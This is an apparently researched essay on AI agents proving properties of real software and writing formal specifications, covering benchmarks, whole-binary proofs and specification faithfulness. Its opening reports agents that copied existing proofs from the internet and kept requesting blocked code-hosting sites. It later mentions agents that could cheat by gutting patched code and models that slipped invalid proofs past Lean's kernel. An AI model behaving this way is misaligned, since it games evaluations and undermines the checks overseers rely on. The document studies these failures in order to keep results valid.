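Lwin had to work hard to keep the results valid. In exploratory runs, some agents found copies of the original proofs on the internet or elsewhere on the computer and submitted nearly identical text. Lwin then blocked all network access except to the model's provider. In one later evaluation, agents working on 26 of the tasks still made 425 requests to public code-hosting sites, all of which failed. Failed logins caused the opposite error, which was just as easy to miss, by producing 229 records of failed proofs when no model had run.

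A large codebase can also contain gaps that a new proof inherits. Any theorem that relies on a lemma marked "sorry" depends on an unproved claim. Xin and colleagues had meant to exclude such cases, but Lwin found six in the subset. Six more tasks could inherit a dependence on compiled code that Lean's kernel doesn't check. Under a strict rule that allows only Lean's three standard axioms, 89 of the 100 proofs from Claude Code with Opus 5 pass. The gaps were already in the projects' own lemmas, so the agent hadn't cheated. Lean lists these extra assumptions on request, but a team will find them only if someone checks the list.

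### Long chains of lemmas

*Dependency depth* is the length of the longest chain of definitions and lemmas that a statement depends on. A proof that the gas alarm sounds in time might use a lemma about the age of cached readings, which uses a lemma about when the cache refreshes, which uses the definition of the clock. The theorem would then have a depth of three. About half of the theorems in VeriSoftBench have a depth of at least five, and around a tenth have a depth greater than twelve.

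Depth correlated with failure more strongly than anything else Xin and colleagues measured. With full-repository context, its correlation with Gemini's success was −0.356, while the correlation for the number of items a theorem mentions directly was weaker than −0.19. Some of this reflects differences between projects, because depth's correlation weakens to −0.208 among theorems from the same project. The remaining effect is modest and leaves most of the variation in success unexplained.

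Xin and colleagues also report that Gemini's curated success rate was 38.0% at depths 1 to 3, 25.5% at 4 to 6, and 21.1% at 7 or more. These rates are too low to fit the overall score of 41.0%, because even if all 500 theorems were in the shallowest group, a rate of 38.0% would give 190 proofs, not 205. The paper's appendix gives an overall rate of 40.4%, which is still too high, and doesn't explain the mismatch. A fourth group with a depth of zero could explain it, but according to the VeriSoftBench project page, every task has dependencies within its project. The group rates may come from a different set of runs. Like the correlation, they show success falling as depth increases, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

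Better evidence comes from agents that had full access to files and tools. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt parts of 43 real software projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. In one version of the test, agents had 90 minutes per project to prove that code they couldn't change met every specification. In the other, they also wrote the code.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. It proved 85.8% of the specifications for the fixed code but completed only 25 of the 43 projects. When it wrote the code as well, it proved 87.3% and completed 27. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10 projects with the fixed code and 8 when it also wrote the code. Ten projects were not completed by any agent in either version.

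A project has 63 specifications on average. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 85.8% chance of proving each one, it would complete an average-sized project about once in 16,000 tries (0.858⁶³). It did far better because its failures clustered. It finished many projects entirely and left whole groups of related specifications unproved in others. Ye and colleagues found that the specifications in such a group typically needed the same few missing *invariants*, facts that remain true however the program runs. An agent can use these invariants in many proofs once it finds them, but until then retrying each specification helps little.

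Depth here is the length of the chain of helper lemmas behind a specification, counted in one complete GPT-5.5 solution for each project it finished. For fixed code, the other agents and runs succeeded on 80.1% of specifications that needed no helper and 39.1% of those with chains of four or more. This doesn't prove that longer chains cause failure, because statements that are hard for other reasons also tend to need more helpers.

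Specifications that used a definition supplied with the project failed 14.9 percentage points more often than others in the same project, and those that called the same function repeatedly failed 11.7 points more often. Mentioning several functions or another module made almost no difference by itself, so the number of files involved is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be.

### Which explanations survive

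Limited attempts and missing tools explain much of the early gap. The scores of 5% on cryptographic code and 2% on verification conditions can't show that AI is worse at software proofs than at mathematics, because the models had fewer attempts and tools than AI has when it succeeds at mathematics. A fair test would use a current agent that can run HOL Light and read the library's definitions.

Finding the right lemma was an obstacle for models that had to work from a prompt. In about half of Gemini's failures on VeriSoftBench, the first error Lean reported was a reference to a name that didn't exist. An agent that can search the project can correct this kind of error, which may be one reason the newer scores are so much higher. Lwin didn't test the same model with and without each tool, so it's unknown how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better tools.

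Unfamiliar definitions don't seem to be a serious barrier for strong general-purpose models. Opus 5 proved all 100 theorems, which required using definitions that exist only in those projects. In 2025, DeepSeek R1 had already applied a standard textbook technique to a definition particular to hs-to-coq and produced a shorter proof than the human one.

The explanation least weakened by the newer results is that these proofs need long chains of lemmas. The agents that Ye and colleagues tested could read every file and run Lean freely, but they still did much worse where a proof needed several layers of new lemmas. The main rival explanation is that the agents ran out of time. Claude Opus 4.8 left about 78% of its unproved specifications without any proof text, and it was still writing when the 90-minute limit ended the run. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since then.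 Running one of those on the unfinished projects without a time limit, and then again with the missing invariants supplied, would show whether the agents lacked time or couldn't find the right invariants.

The jump from 65 theorems to between 93 and 100 in most agents matches the prediction of people who expect skill to carry over. It is also consistent with the view that everything depends on written specifications, since each theorem came with a complete formal statement. It is hardest to reconcile with the claim that models do well only on tasks close to their training, unless they had seen these public projects before. Ye and colleagues reduced that risk by using Lean versions with no published proofs, and GPT-5.5 still proved more than 85% of the specifications. But it left at least one specification unproved in 18 of the 43 projects with fixed code, and each of those projects may still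 contain a bug that a complete set of proofs would have ruled out.

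## Proofs about whole programs and what they leave out

In the autumn of 2026, AI agents completed proofs about whole compiled programs, including widely used open-source libraries, part of the Signal messenger and a small operating system. This is the strongest evidence so far that skill at proving theorems carries over to large software. Each proof concerns a *binary*, the file of instructions that the processor runs, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs. Readers still have to trust that the theorem states the right property and that the formal model matches the real machine.

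### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem ran the project that covers the most software. Claude proved that 239 test programs from 123 libraries never crash. Nobody had to write a new specification, because the libraries already had fuzz tests.

Each fuzz test has a short program called a *harness*, which takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The harness for an image library might try to open the bytes as a picture. A proof covers every possible string, while fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. There are 256¹⁰ strings of just ten bytes, and trying them all at a million runs a second would take 38 billion years.

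Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turns a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one binary for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that turn an illegal memory access into a crash, because such an access might otherwise corrupt data silently.
2. A program combines this binary with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the binary ends normally, whatever the modelled operating system does and wherever it places the binary in memory.
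3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a bug that makes the theorem false, it patches the library. The program then generates a new theorem for the patched binary, and Claude proves that one.

The AI can easily cheat at the fourth step, since a library that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for an audit.

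OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total. Roughly 600,000 of them cover a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Most of these lines will only ever be checked by the kernel, not read by a person. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the bugs need an input of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to produce.

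Many harnesses compress some data, decompress it, and deliberately crash if the result differs from the original, so a proof that such a harness never crashes also shows that no data gets lost. OpenNET describes two further proofs with fuller specifications. In one, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the format's published standard. In the other, Claude produced an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the usual Python interpreter, behaves.

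That second proof can't show that the description matches the real CPython. The project tested the match by running more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this kind of comparison for the first of their two questions, whether a formal model matches the code.

### The machine in the theorem and the machine on the desk

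The theorem covers a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with every library it needs built into the same file, on hardware that never malfunctions. Few people run these libraries that way. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's own remark that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". People also usually load the standard C library as a separate file when the program starts.

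The binary that Claude verified is therefore not the one on most people's computers. A mistake in the source code will usually affect both, so the proof is still good evidence about the source. But it doesn't rule out faults that a different compiler, C library or processor would introduce.

The 64 MB limit matters less, because the project can raise it by generating a new theorem and repeating the proof. Repeating proofs still uses many tokens, though, and Lim and colleagues list reducing that number among the improvements the method needs. Outsiders can already recheck some of the work, since the proofs for 32 of the libraries are public.

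A program can run on the right machine without ever crashing and still give wrong answers. Logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026).

### A fault that appears on the second read

A harness also fixes how the program uses the library. Lim and colleagues give an invented example of a library that reads a stream of data in pieces and records the stream's total length and the current position in it. When a program requests bytes, the library should return no more than the number remaining, but it mistakenly compares the request with the total length.

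The harness opens a stream, reads from it once, and closes it. On the first read the position is zero, so the number of bytes remaining equals the total and the mistake has no effect. The theorem "this harness never crashes" is true, and a proof assistant would accept a proof of it.

Now suppose a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then tries to read another 40. Only 24 remain, but the library checks the request against the full 64, so it copies 40 bytes. The last 16 come from whatever is next in memory. The library is designed for reading in pieces, so this is a correct use of it.

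Lim and colleagues measured the share of each library's public functions that appear in its harness, to see how much real harnesses leave out. Across 29 of the libraries with public proofs, the average was 22.1%, raised by a few small libraries, and the median was 9.4%. For cJSON, a popular library for reading data files, the figure was 6.5%.

These percentages probably make the proofs look weaker than they are. One function that parses untrusted data can contain most of a library's risk, and calling it also exercises internal code that the count leaves out. But a harness can call every function in just one order, so full coverage wouldn't have exposed the fault in the stream example.

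Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which reads its input as a list of instructions such as "open, read 40, read 40, close". It skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof about this harness covers every program that uses the library correctly. AI agents worked out the rules from the code and documentation and wrote harnesses for the 29 libraries. On average, the harnesses mention 89.3% of the public functions. Fuzzing with them found new bugs.

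So far these are only challenges for others to prove. They are harder than the original theorems because the new harness allows call sequences of any length, while the old one makes a fixed sequence that a prover can follow from start to finish. For the stream library, a prover would have to find the invariant that the position never exceeds the total length, and show that every function preserves it. Missing invariants also left whole groups of specifications unproved in the tests by Ye and colleagues, so the Anthropic–Theorem proofs don't show that agents have overcome that difficulty.

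### Secrecy, several cores and code written at run time

Other projects have removed some of these limits. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Code proves much more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied it to libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages, as compiled for the ARM processors found in most phones. The properties they proved include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after an attacker has broken into it.

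An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean on their own. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust, which is 0.4% of the length of the Lean code. At the rate of 300 lines an hour assumed earlier for reading code, a reviewer would need about 87 hours to read the trusted lines and more than 21,000 hours to read the proofs. Formal definitions take longer to read than ordinary code, but a small team could still read all 26,000 lines.

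Schock's *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* (2026) reports that the team also tested whether its specification could detect real faults. It put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the copy was unsafe. This rules out a specification so weak that any program satisfies it, but one that catches these two bugs can still miss others. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) also notes that the binary was a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal.

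The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 are working on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. Even simple programs are complicated on x86 because the usual Linux C library, glibc, includes versions of common functions tuned for particular processors. The text-comparison function that glibc used on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions, compared with 14 in the simpler C library that the RISC-V project used. Leip reports a proof that covers one program from launch to exit.

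Its theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The processor must match the one in Zellic's development machine, and Linux must never refuse a request for memory, one of the assumptions that Tolmach and Klaus wanted teams to settle before proving anything. The theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc starts up. Zellic calls this a research preview, and the project had begun only about six weeks earlier.

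In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) included concurrency in their verification of xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. Their model has eight processor cores running at once, with interrupts and power failures that can happen at any moment. One of their theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can respond only with "hello world" or an error from a permitted list.

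The proof took 102 days and 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, most of which its developers had written without verification in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications, and their prompts to the agents contained about three times as much text as their paper.

The "hello world" theorem limits what the system may print, but a computer that never printed anything would still satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 in an emulator and saw that it does respond. They haven't proved that secret data can't leak from one process to another, which would matter a great deal on a shared computer.

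The remaining project concerns the part of a web browser that speeds up JavaScript by translating it into machine instructions as it runs. Attackers commonly exploit mistakes in that translation to break into browsers. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine whose code and proofs AI agents wrote in four weeks, guided by one researcher. The theorem rules out crashes, including attempts to access forbidden memory, in any machine code the engine can generate for any JavaScript program, but it doesn't show that the engine calculates correctly.

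The source of the specification and the machine model differed between projects:

| Software | Specification | Machine model | Proof size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 123 libraries | Existing fuzz tests, converted automatically | Theorem's model of RISC-V and single-threaded Linux processes | About 600,000 lines per binary |
| libsignal | An AI agent guided by people | AlphaProof Code's model of ARM instructions | 6.5 million lines |
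| x86 program with glibc | Zellic and V12 | Their own model of x86 and Linux processes | Not given |
| xv6 | Two researchers, helped by agents | The official RISC-V model, plus the researchers' model of memory, devices and power failures | 1.6 million lines |
| SafeJIT | One researcher and AI agents | The official RISC-V model, an independent x86 model and a model of Linux processes | 485,000 lines |

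### Bugs in systems that people had already verified

These projects are too new to have much of a record in use, but older verified systems have been tested for years. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr reported the best-known test in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point.

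The verified compiler CompCert also had errors at first, in the part that reads the source program, which the proof did not yet cover. In another fault, CompCert sometimes supplied a number too large for an instruction's 16-bit field. Its formal model of the processor didn't include this limit because the developers expected a later tool to catch such numbers. The tool did catch them, so the build failed instead of producing a wrong program.

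After CompCert's developers fixed these problems, tests using six years of processor time found no more wrong code. CompCert was also the only compiler tested that had no errors in the middle stages, which optimise a program. That comparison is some of the best evidence that a proof makes a practical difference.

Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three systems that each run across several computers, including one built with Verdi, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the layer that sends messages over the network or stores data on disk. Others were in specifications and verification tools, and one tool reported success even though its prover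 had crashed.

A newer case is lean-zip, the compression library that Morrison and Claude rewrote in Lean. One of the two bugs that fuzzing exposed was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The other was in unverified code that reads archive files. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, described the experience of fuzzing CompCert 15 years earlier as "very similar".

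The developers of seL4, Klein and colleagues, acknowledged in a 2009 paper that their proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware are all correct. Devices that can write directly to memory also have to be switched off or trusted. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors and proved that seL4 keeps one program's data from another. The xv6 proof covers start-up code, assembly and devices that write to memory from the beginning, but it lacks that guarantee of secrecy, so neither operating system is simply "more verified" than the other.

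A fault in the proof checker would be more serious than any of these, because it could undermine every theorem the checker has accepted. Kruer notes that models have gotten invalid proofs past Lean through bugs in its kernel, though Kleppmann calls getting an invalid proof past a checker "virtually impossible". A second, unrelated checker would help protect against such faults. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole proof from Rocq to Lean, so a false step would now have to get past both kernels.

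### Errors that make a proof easier

All of these failures were in a proof's assumptions or in code it didn't cover. This is partly a matter of logic, because a true theorem whose assumptions hold has no counterexamples, so any fault must be somewhere else. The same would be true of a proof that covered almost nothing. The pattern is still informative because testers also searched the code the proofs covered and kept finding no errors, where comparable unverified software had plenty.

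The proofs also exposed many bugs inside the boundary while they were still being written. In the xv6 project, 11 of the 13 bugs were in the operating system. The other two were in the official RISC-V model, which the processor's own standards body maintains, and in the software that translates that model into Lean. People found the bug in the model only because they tried to prove something substantial with it.

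They might not have found the mistake if it had made the proof easier. When a model describes the machine as behaving worse than it really does, some true statement becomes impossible to prove and somebody investigates. But if the model is too optimistic, the proof gets easier and nobody has a reason to look. The optimistic errors are therefore both more dangerous and more likely to survive.

SafeJIT shows the benefit of a less optimistic model. An engine that writes new code has to clear the *instruction cache*, which holds copies of recent instructions, so that the processor doesn't run outdated copies. In Ebner's model, running an outdated copy is a crash, and the verification revealed that the engine didn't check whether clearing the cache had worked. If the model had assumed that clearing always works, the proof would not have needed that check.

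An optimistic formal model could also hide the gas alarm's fault. If the cache in the model always returned the current concentration, "the siren sounds within 10 seconds" would be easy to prove, but the real siren would still stay silent. If one AI writes both the program and the model of its surroundings, it may well make the same mistake in both. Comparing the model with the real system, as the project did for Python, is a better safeguard than another proof based on the same model.

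### What the boundary means for each position

These results do most to support the view that skill carries over. Claude and other agents wrote proofs about real compiled code that nobody had simplified for them, on a scale that would have taken experts many years. Verification has clearly become cheaper, as Kleppmann predicted, at least for some properties. A 600,000-line proof also has to keep a very large number of intermediate results consistent, which counts against the idea that models can only manage short arguments.

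The results are less encouraging for De Moura's hope that each verified layer passes its guarantees to whoever builds on it. In Lim and colleagues' example, a theorem about reading once from a stream guarantees nothing about a program that reads twice. To rely on a verified library, users need to know which calls the theorem covers and in which order, which the label "verified" doesn't specify.

Writing a rigorous specification took less work than sceptics such as Kruer expected, because "this program never crashes" applies to almost any program and existing tests supplied the rest with almost no extra effort. Their argument that specification is laborious still holds for properties specific to one product. Experts guided the work on Signal's secrecy and on xv6, and they supplied or reviewed the parts that no proof kernel could check. These projects are therefore poor evidence that an AI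 could do safety-critical work unsupervised.

The view that everything depends on written specifications fits the results best. Agents proved the properties written in the harnesses and formal definitions, and known faults appeared where a specification was missing, too narrow or too optimistic. But what is specified isn't fixed, because agents have started to add to it by working out a library's rules for themselves. Lim and colleagues checked those rules against the documentation and didn't have to rewrite any of the harnesses, but this check works only for documented rules.

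## Can AI state the requirements that nobody wrote down?

If AI's success depends on written specifications, it should be good at putting stated requirements into formal language and bad at supplying unstated ones. The results so far depend on how much information the AI has to work from. Translating a complete statement from ordinary language is easiest. Inferring a requirement from code is harder, especially when the code is wrong, and supplying one that exists only in an engineer's memory is hardest.

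### Translating a complete statement

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proving them. Lean can't check whether a translation keeps the textbook's meaning, so two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded every translation that compiled. A translation passed if both models gave it at least 9 out of 10.

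An agent built on GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, wrote 198 statements that compiled (87.2% of the total), but only 131 passed (57.7% of the total). Human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were errors, so at least 27% of the statements that compiled had the wrong meaning.

One of the errors concerned a textbook claim that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1, if multiplying or inverting its members always gives another member. The textbook took for granted that every matrix in the set has an inverse. The agent left that condition out of its translation, which still looks exact and got 10 out of 10 from Gemini. But some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of such a matrix as zero. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation,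 because 0 × 0 = 0 and the "inverse" of 0 is 0, yet it doesn't contain the identity.

Feedback from Lean helps a great deal with proofs, but its effect here was mixed, because error messages help a model write valid Lean but don't help it work out what the textbook meant. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and 45 of those passed. With Lean's error messages, 203 compiled and 127 passed, but the number that compiled and failed also rose, from 9 to 76.

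Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one attempt at each statement and no tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's attempts, compared with 20.7% of its own single attempts. It rejected 54 statements that compiled, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed them and classified only four as translation errors. The improvement is large despite three reasons for caution: Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, the review had missed about one error in six in a test against human labels, and the textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

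Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes, and we should expect the share of mistaken rejections to rise as models improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good statements and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the statements are bad, it correctly rejects 27% of all statements and wrongly rejects 7%, so 79% of its rejections are right. If only 1% are bad, it correctly rejects 0.9% and wrongly rejects 9.9%, so only 8% of its rejections are right. A team that used an older model to check a newer one's specifications could spend most of its time on false alarms.

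### A false claim that Lean accepts

When an AI translates a false claim into a formal statement, it should preserve the error so that someone can find it. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering 12,784 correct steps from mathematical solutions so that nearly all of them became false. A faithful translation of a false step is also false and has no valid proof, so if a prover finds a proof, the translation must have changed the meaning. Cornish and colleagues call this *silent correction*.

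One of their examples starts from the equation 3^*x* = 5, so 3^(*x*+2) = 9 × 5 = 45. The researchers changed a 45 in this step to 51, making it false. Kimina, a small model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, then declared *x* to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). But no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, because 3⁰, 3¹ and 3² are 1, 3 and 9, and higher powers are larger still.

The formal statement now rests on an impossible assumption, and in logic any conclusion follows from one. Lean would therefore accept a proof of the step with 51 in it, or with a million. Kimina's translation of the original step had correctly made *x* a real number, which allows the solution *x* ≈ 1.46.

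Software specifications can fail in the same way. If a specification assumes that a gas reading is both less than 10 seconds old and more than 60 seconds old, every program satisfies it, because no reading can meet the assumption.

All four of the small specialised models that Cornish and colleagues tested often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, generally made them most often. The likely cause is training aimed at Lean code with valid proofs. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made them much less often. The test detects only translations that turn a false claim into a true one or the reverse, so it gives a minimum for how often each model changes the meaning.

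### Conditions on inputs and outputs

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write program specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Each specification had two conditions, one for valid inputs and one for correct outputs. The researchers then tested the conditions by running them as code on known examples, including inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs.

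Their simplest illustration is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from 0, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification can go wrong in several ways:

- The output condition requires only that the position contains a 20. It then accepts position 3, so a wrong program can pass verification.
- The input condition requires every number to be larger than the one before. It then rejects this list, and the proof covers no list with repeated numbers.
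- The input condition omits the requirement that the list is sorted. The program then has to work on unsorted lists too, which the usual fast search method doesn't, so a correct program fails verification.

An engineer would probably discover the missing sorting requirement, because the proof would fail. The other two mistakes make the proof easier, so they tend to go unnoticed, as over-optimistic machine models do. *VerusEval* (2026) points out that a verifier's acceptance doesn't rule out a specification that also allows wrong results. When Ye and colleagues built their benchmark of verified projects, their automatic audit could show that a specification could be satisfied but not that it was correct or complete, so people reviewed every one.

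Agarwal and colleagues tested models from early 2026. With a budget of $2.50 per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test on 77.8% of problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. If the tests had left out the cases that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%.

GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve a problem that it couldn't specify correctly. Agarwal and colleagues had it write Python programs for 187 of the problems where its specification was wrong, and it solved 153. It also missed errors in its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 wrong ones (26%). This model's skill at one compact task (programming) carried over only partly to another (specification) on the same problems.

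Codeforces problems give the rules for inputs in full, so when an agent left one out, missing information wasn't the cause. This counts against the strongest form of the specification view. Newer models may make fewer of these omissions, given how much they improved on the textbook statements.

### When the code is wrong

An AI that writes a specification for an existing program can usually read both the program and the requirement. Reading the program helps only if the program is correct. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote specifications for faulty programs, only about a quarter of the programs received one that was valid and consistent with the requirement.

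Many of the specifications failed verification, which at least warns the user that something is wrong. Flawed specifications that passed are more dangerous because they give no such warning. In these cases, GPT-5.4-mini more often copied the bug from the faulty code into the specification as a requirement than wrote a specification that was merely too weak, by 17 to 12 in one test condition and 21 to 13 in another. When the specification requires the bug, a proof confirms that the program has it.

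For example, an AI that read only the gas alarm's cache might write "a reading is at most 60 seconds old". This describes the code accurately but is the wrong requirement for the plant.

### Modelling a system or reciting its textbook

An accurate description of what code does is still useful, because engineers can compare it with what they want. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had AI write such descriptions for eleven real pieces of software in TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. The software ranged from a 213-line lock in an operating system to the 5,360 lines of leader-election code in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers.

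*Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, a 2026 SIGOPS article by the benchmark's developers, describes their later experience with newer models. In one case, they asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd's own code. Etcd is a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, which agree on each change by a published method called Raft. Claude's model looked polished, passed the syntax check and ran in a model checker (a program that explores the states a formal model can reach). But according to the article, it was the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little about Etcd in it.

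To distinguish modelling from reciting, the developers measure *conformance*. It would be simpler to compare each AI-written model with a correct one. Cheng and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, based on an operating system called Hyperkernel, that assumes a correct specification exists, but few real systems have one. Their method uses the running system instead:

1. The developers add logging to the code and run it.
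2. They cut the log into short windows. Each contains the system's state before an action, the action itself, and the state afterwards.
3. For each window, the model checker tests whether the same action in the AI's model can lead from the first state to the second.
4. Each action gets a pass rate.

Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper failed this test in two ways. A ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from each other server, but the model added each new vote to a set without removing the old one. Suppose server B votes for A and then switches to C. The log shows one vote from B, but the model has two, so the window fails. A later step counts the votes, so B's votes could count towards both A and C.

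Servers in the AI's model also rejected any message from a later election round. A real server in round 1 that receives a message from round 2 moves to round 2 and then handles the message. Moves like this happen in every election. The model's servers couldn't make them, so checking the model would never reveal a bug that appears after such a move.

Across 11 language models, syntax scores were close to 100%, but even the latest leading models, from around the first half of 2026, averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. The invariants test checks whether a formal model obeys the rules that the real system should always follow. Scores on it varied widely, from 16% for the weakest model to 81% for Gemini 3.1.

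The 2025 generation did worse on large systems. When Cheng and colleagues prompted four models directly, only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a description of Etcd that ran well enough to test for conformance. It scored 7.69%, which is what one action out of 13 would give. The 2025 models also violated 41.9% of liveness properties but only 8.3% of safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. This is consistent with Wayne's experience that Claude didn't suggest a good liveness property when asked.

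The averages understate what AI can do with better tools. SIGOPS reports that Specula, an agent the same team is developing for this work, gets full scores for conformance and invariants on the benchmark's current tasks. The team also finds that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are already strong at this work. The same was true of proofs in large codebases.

Even full conformance covers only what happened while the system was logging. In one run, nothing used a certain kind of lock request, so there were no windows for testing that action. People also chose which actions the AI should model and wrote the invariants as templates, so Specula's score doesn't show that an AI can think of the right rules by itself. Cheng and colleagues point out that a formal model of the code doesn't necessarily capture what the system's designers required.

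### Finding rules that the code breaks

Anthropic's December 2026 study of logic bugs comes closer to addressing unwritten requirements, because it describes a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, both on historical bugs and in a search for new ones, and found that the simplest methods worked best.

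*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) found that the two best methods were code review by an agent and informal proof. In code review, the agent reads the source code for flaws. For an informal proof, the model tries to argue that the program is correct, and there may be a bug wherever the argument fails.

Informal proof can expose an assumption that nobody stated. Suppose an AI tries to show that the gas alarm's siren sounds within 10 seconds of the gas passing 50 ppm. The alarm module checks its reading every second, so the argument works if the reading is current. The AI has to find out what guarantees that, and when it opens the cache module, it finds that readings are kept for 60 seconds. It didn't need a document connecting the two numbers, but someone had to give it the 10-second rule.

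The method also worked on real software. The programming language Rust is supposed to prevent a program from touching invalid memory unless its author uses the keyword "unsafe". Anthropic asked Claude to prove that it does. Claude instead found dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program without that keyword that reads memory after releasing it. Faisal reports that the bug behind this program had been in the compiler for more than seven years. Claude also found more than 100 flaws in the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the operating system's kernel.

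These results are impressive, but the rule that Claude tested in Rust is famous. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties that every program should have, such as memory safety, from "arbitrary" ones that belong to a single program, such as "every voter can only vote once." Claude could know Rust's promise of memory safety from its training and the language's documentation. The difficult part was reasoning about a large compiler, so the result is good evidence that reasoning skill carries over to large codebases, but weaker evidence that AI can state requirements nobody wrote down.

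A program's text often reveals some of its rules. In an earlier Anthropic project, presented at a 2025 workshop, an agent used this text to write *property-based tests*, which check a general rule against many generated inputs. The researchers told the agent to find the rules in function names, comments, documentation strings and type annotations (declarations of what kind of data a function handles).

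This works only as well as the available clues allow. If the gas alarm's cache had a function called "current_reading", an agent could infer that the reading should be current, write a test for that, and see it fail. If the same function were called "cached_reading", the agent would have no reason to expect a fresh value.

Even a correctly inferred rule may not matter to anyone. Keles (2026) observes in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* that an outside tester doesn't understand a system as well as its maintainer. Keles had filed more than 500 bug reports in a month, and wondered whether cases that billions of users had never hit were important. An AI that infers rules from code is in the same position as an outside tester, unless someone who knows the system tells it which rules matter.

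### Facts that are not in the code

The gas alarm depends on facts that differ in how an AI could learn them:

| Fact | Where an AI could learn it |
| --- | --- |
| The cache keeps a reading for 60 seconds | The cache's code |
| The siren must sound within 10 seconds | The plant's safety document |
| Constant use wears out the sensor | The cache's programmer, or perhaps a manual |
| How much wear the plant will accept | The plant's managers, who may not have decided |
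| How long the installed sensor takes to react to gas | A measurement at the plant |

So far the example has assumed that the sensor reacts instantly. If it takes 4 seconds to register a rise in gas, the cache can keep a reading for at most 10 − 4 = 6 seconds, not 10. An ageing sensor might react more slowly than its manual specifies, so even an AI that had read every document would calculate the wrong limit.

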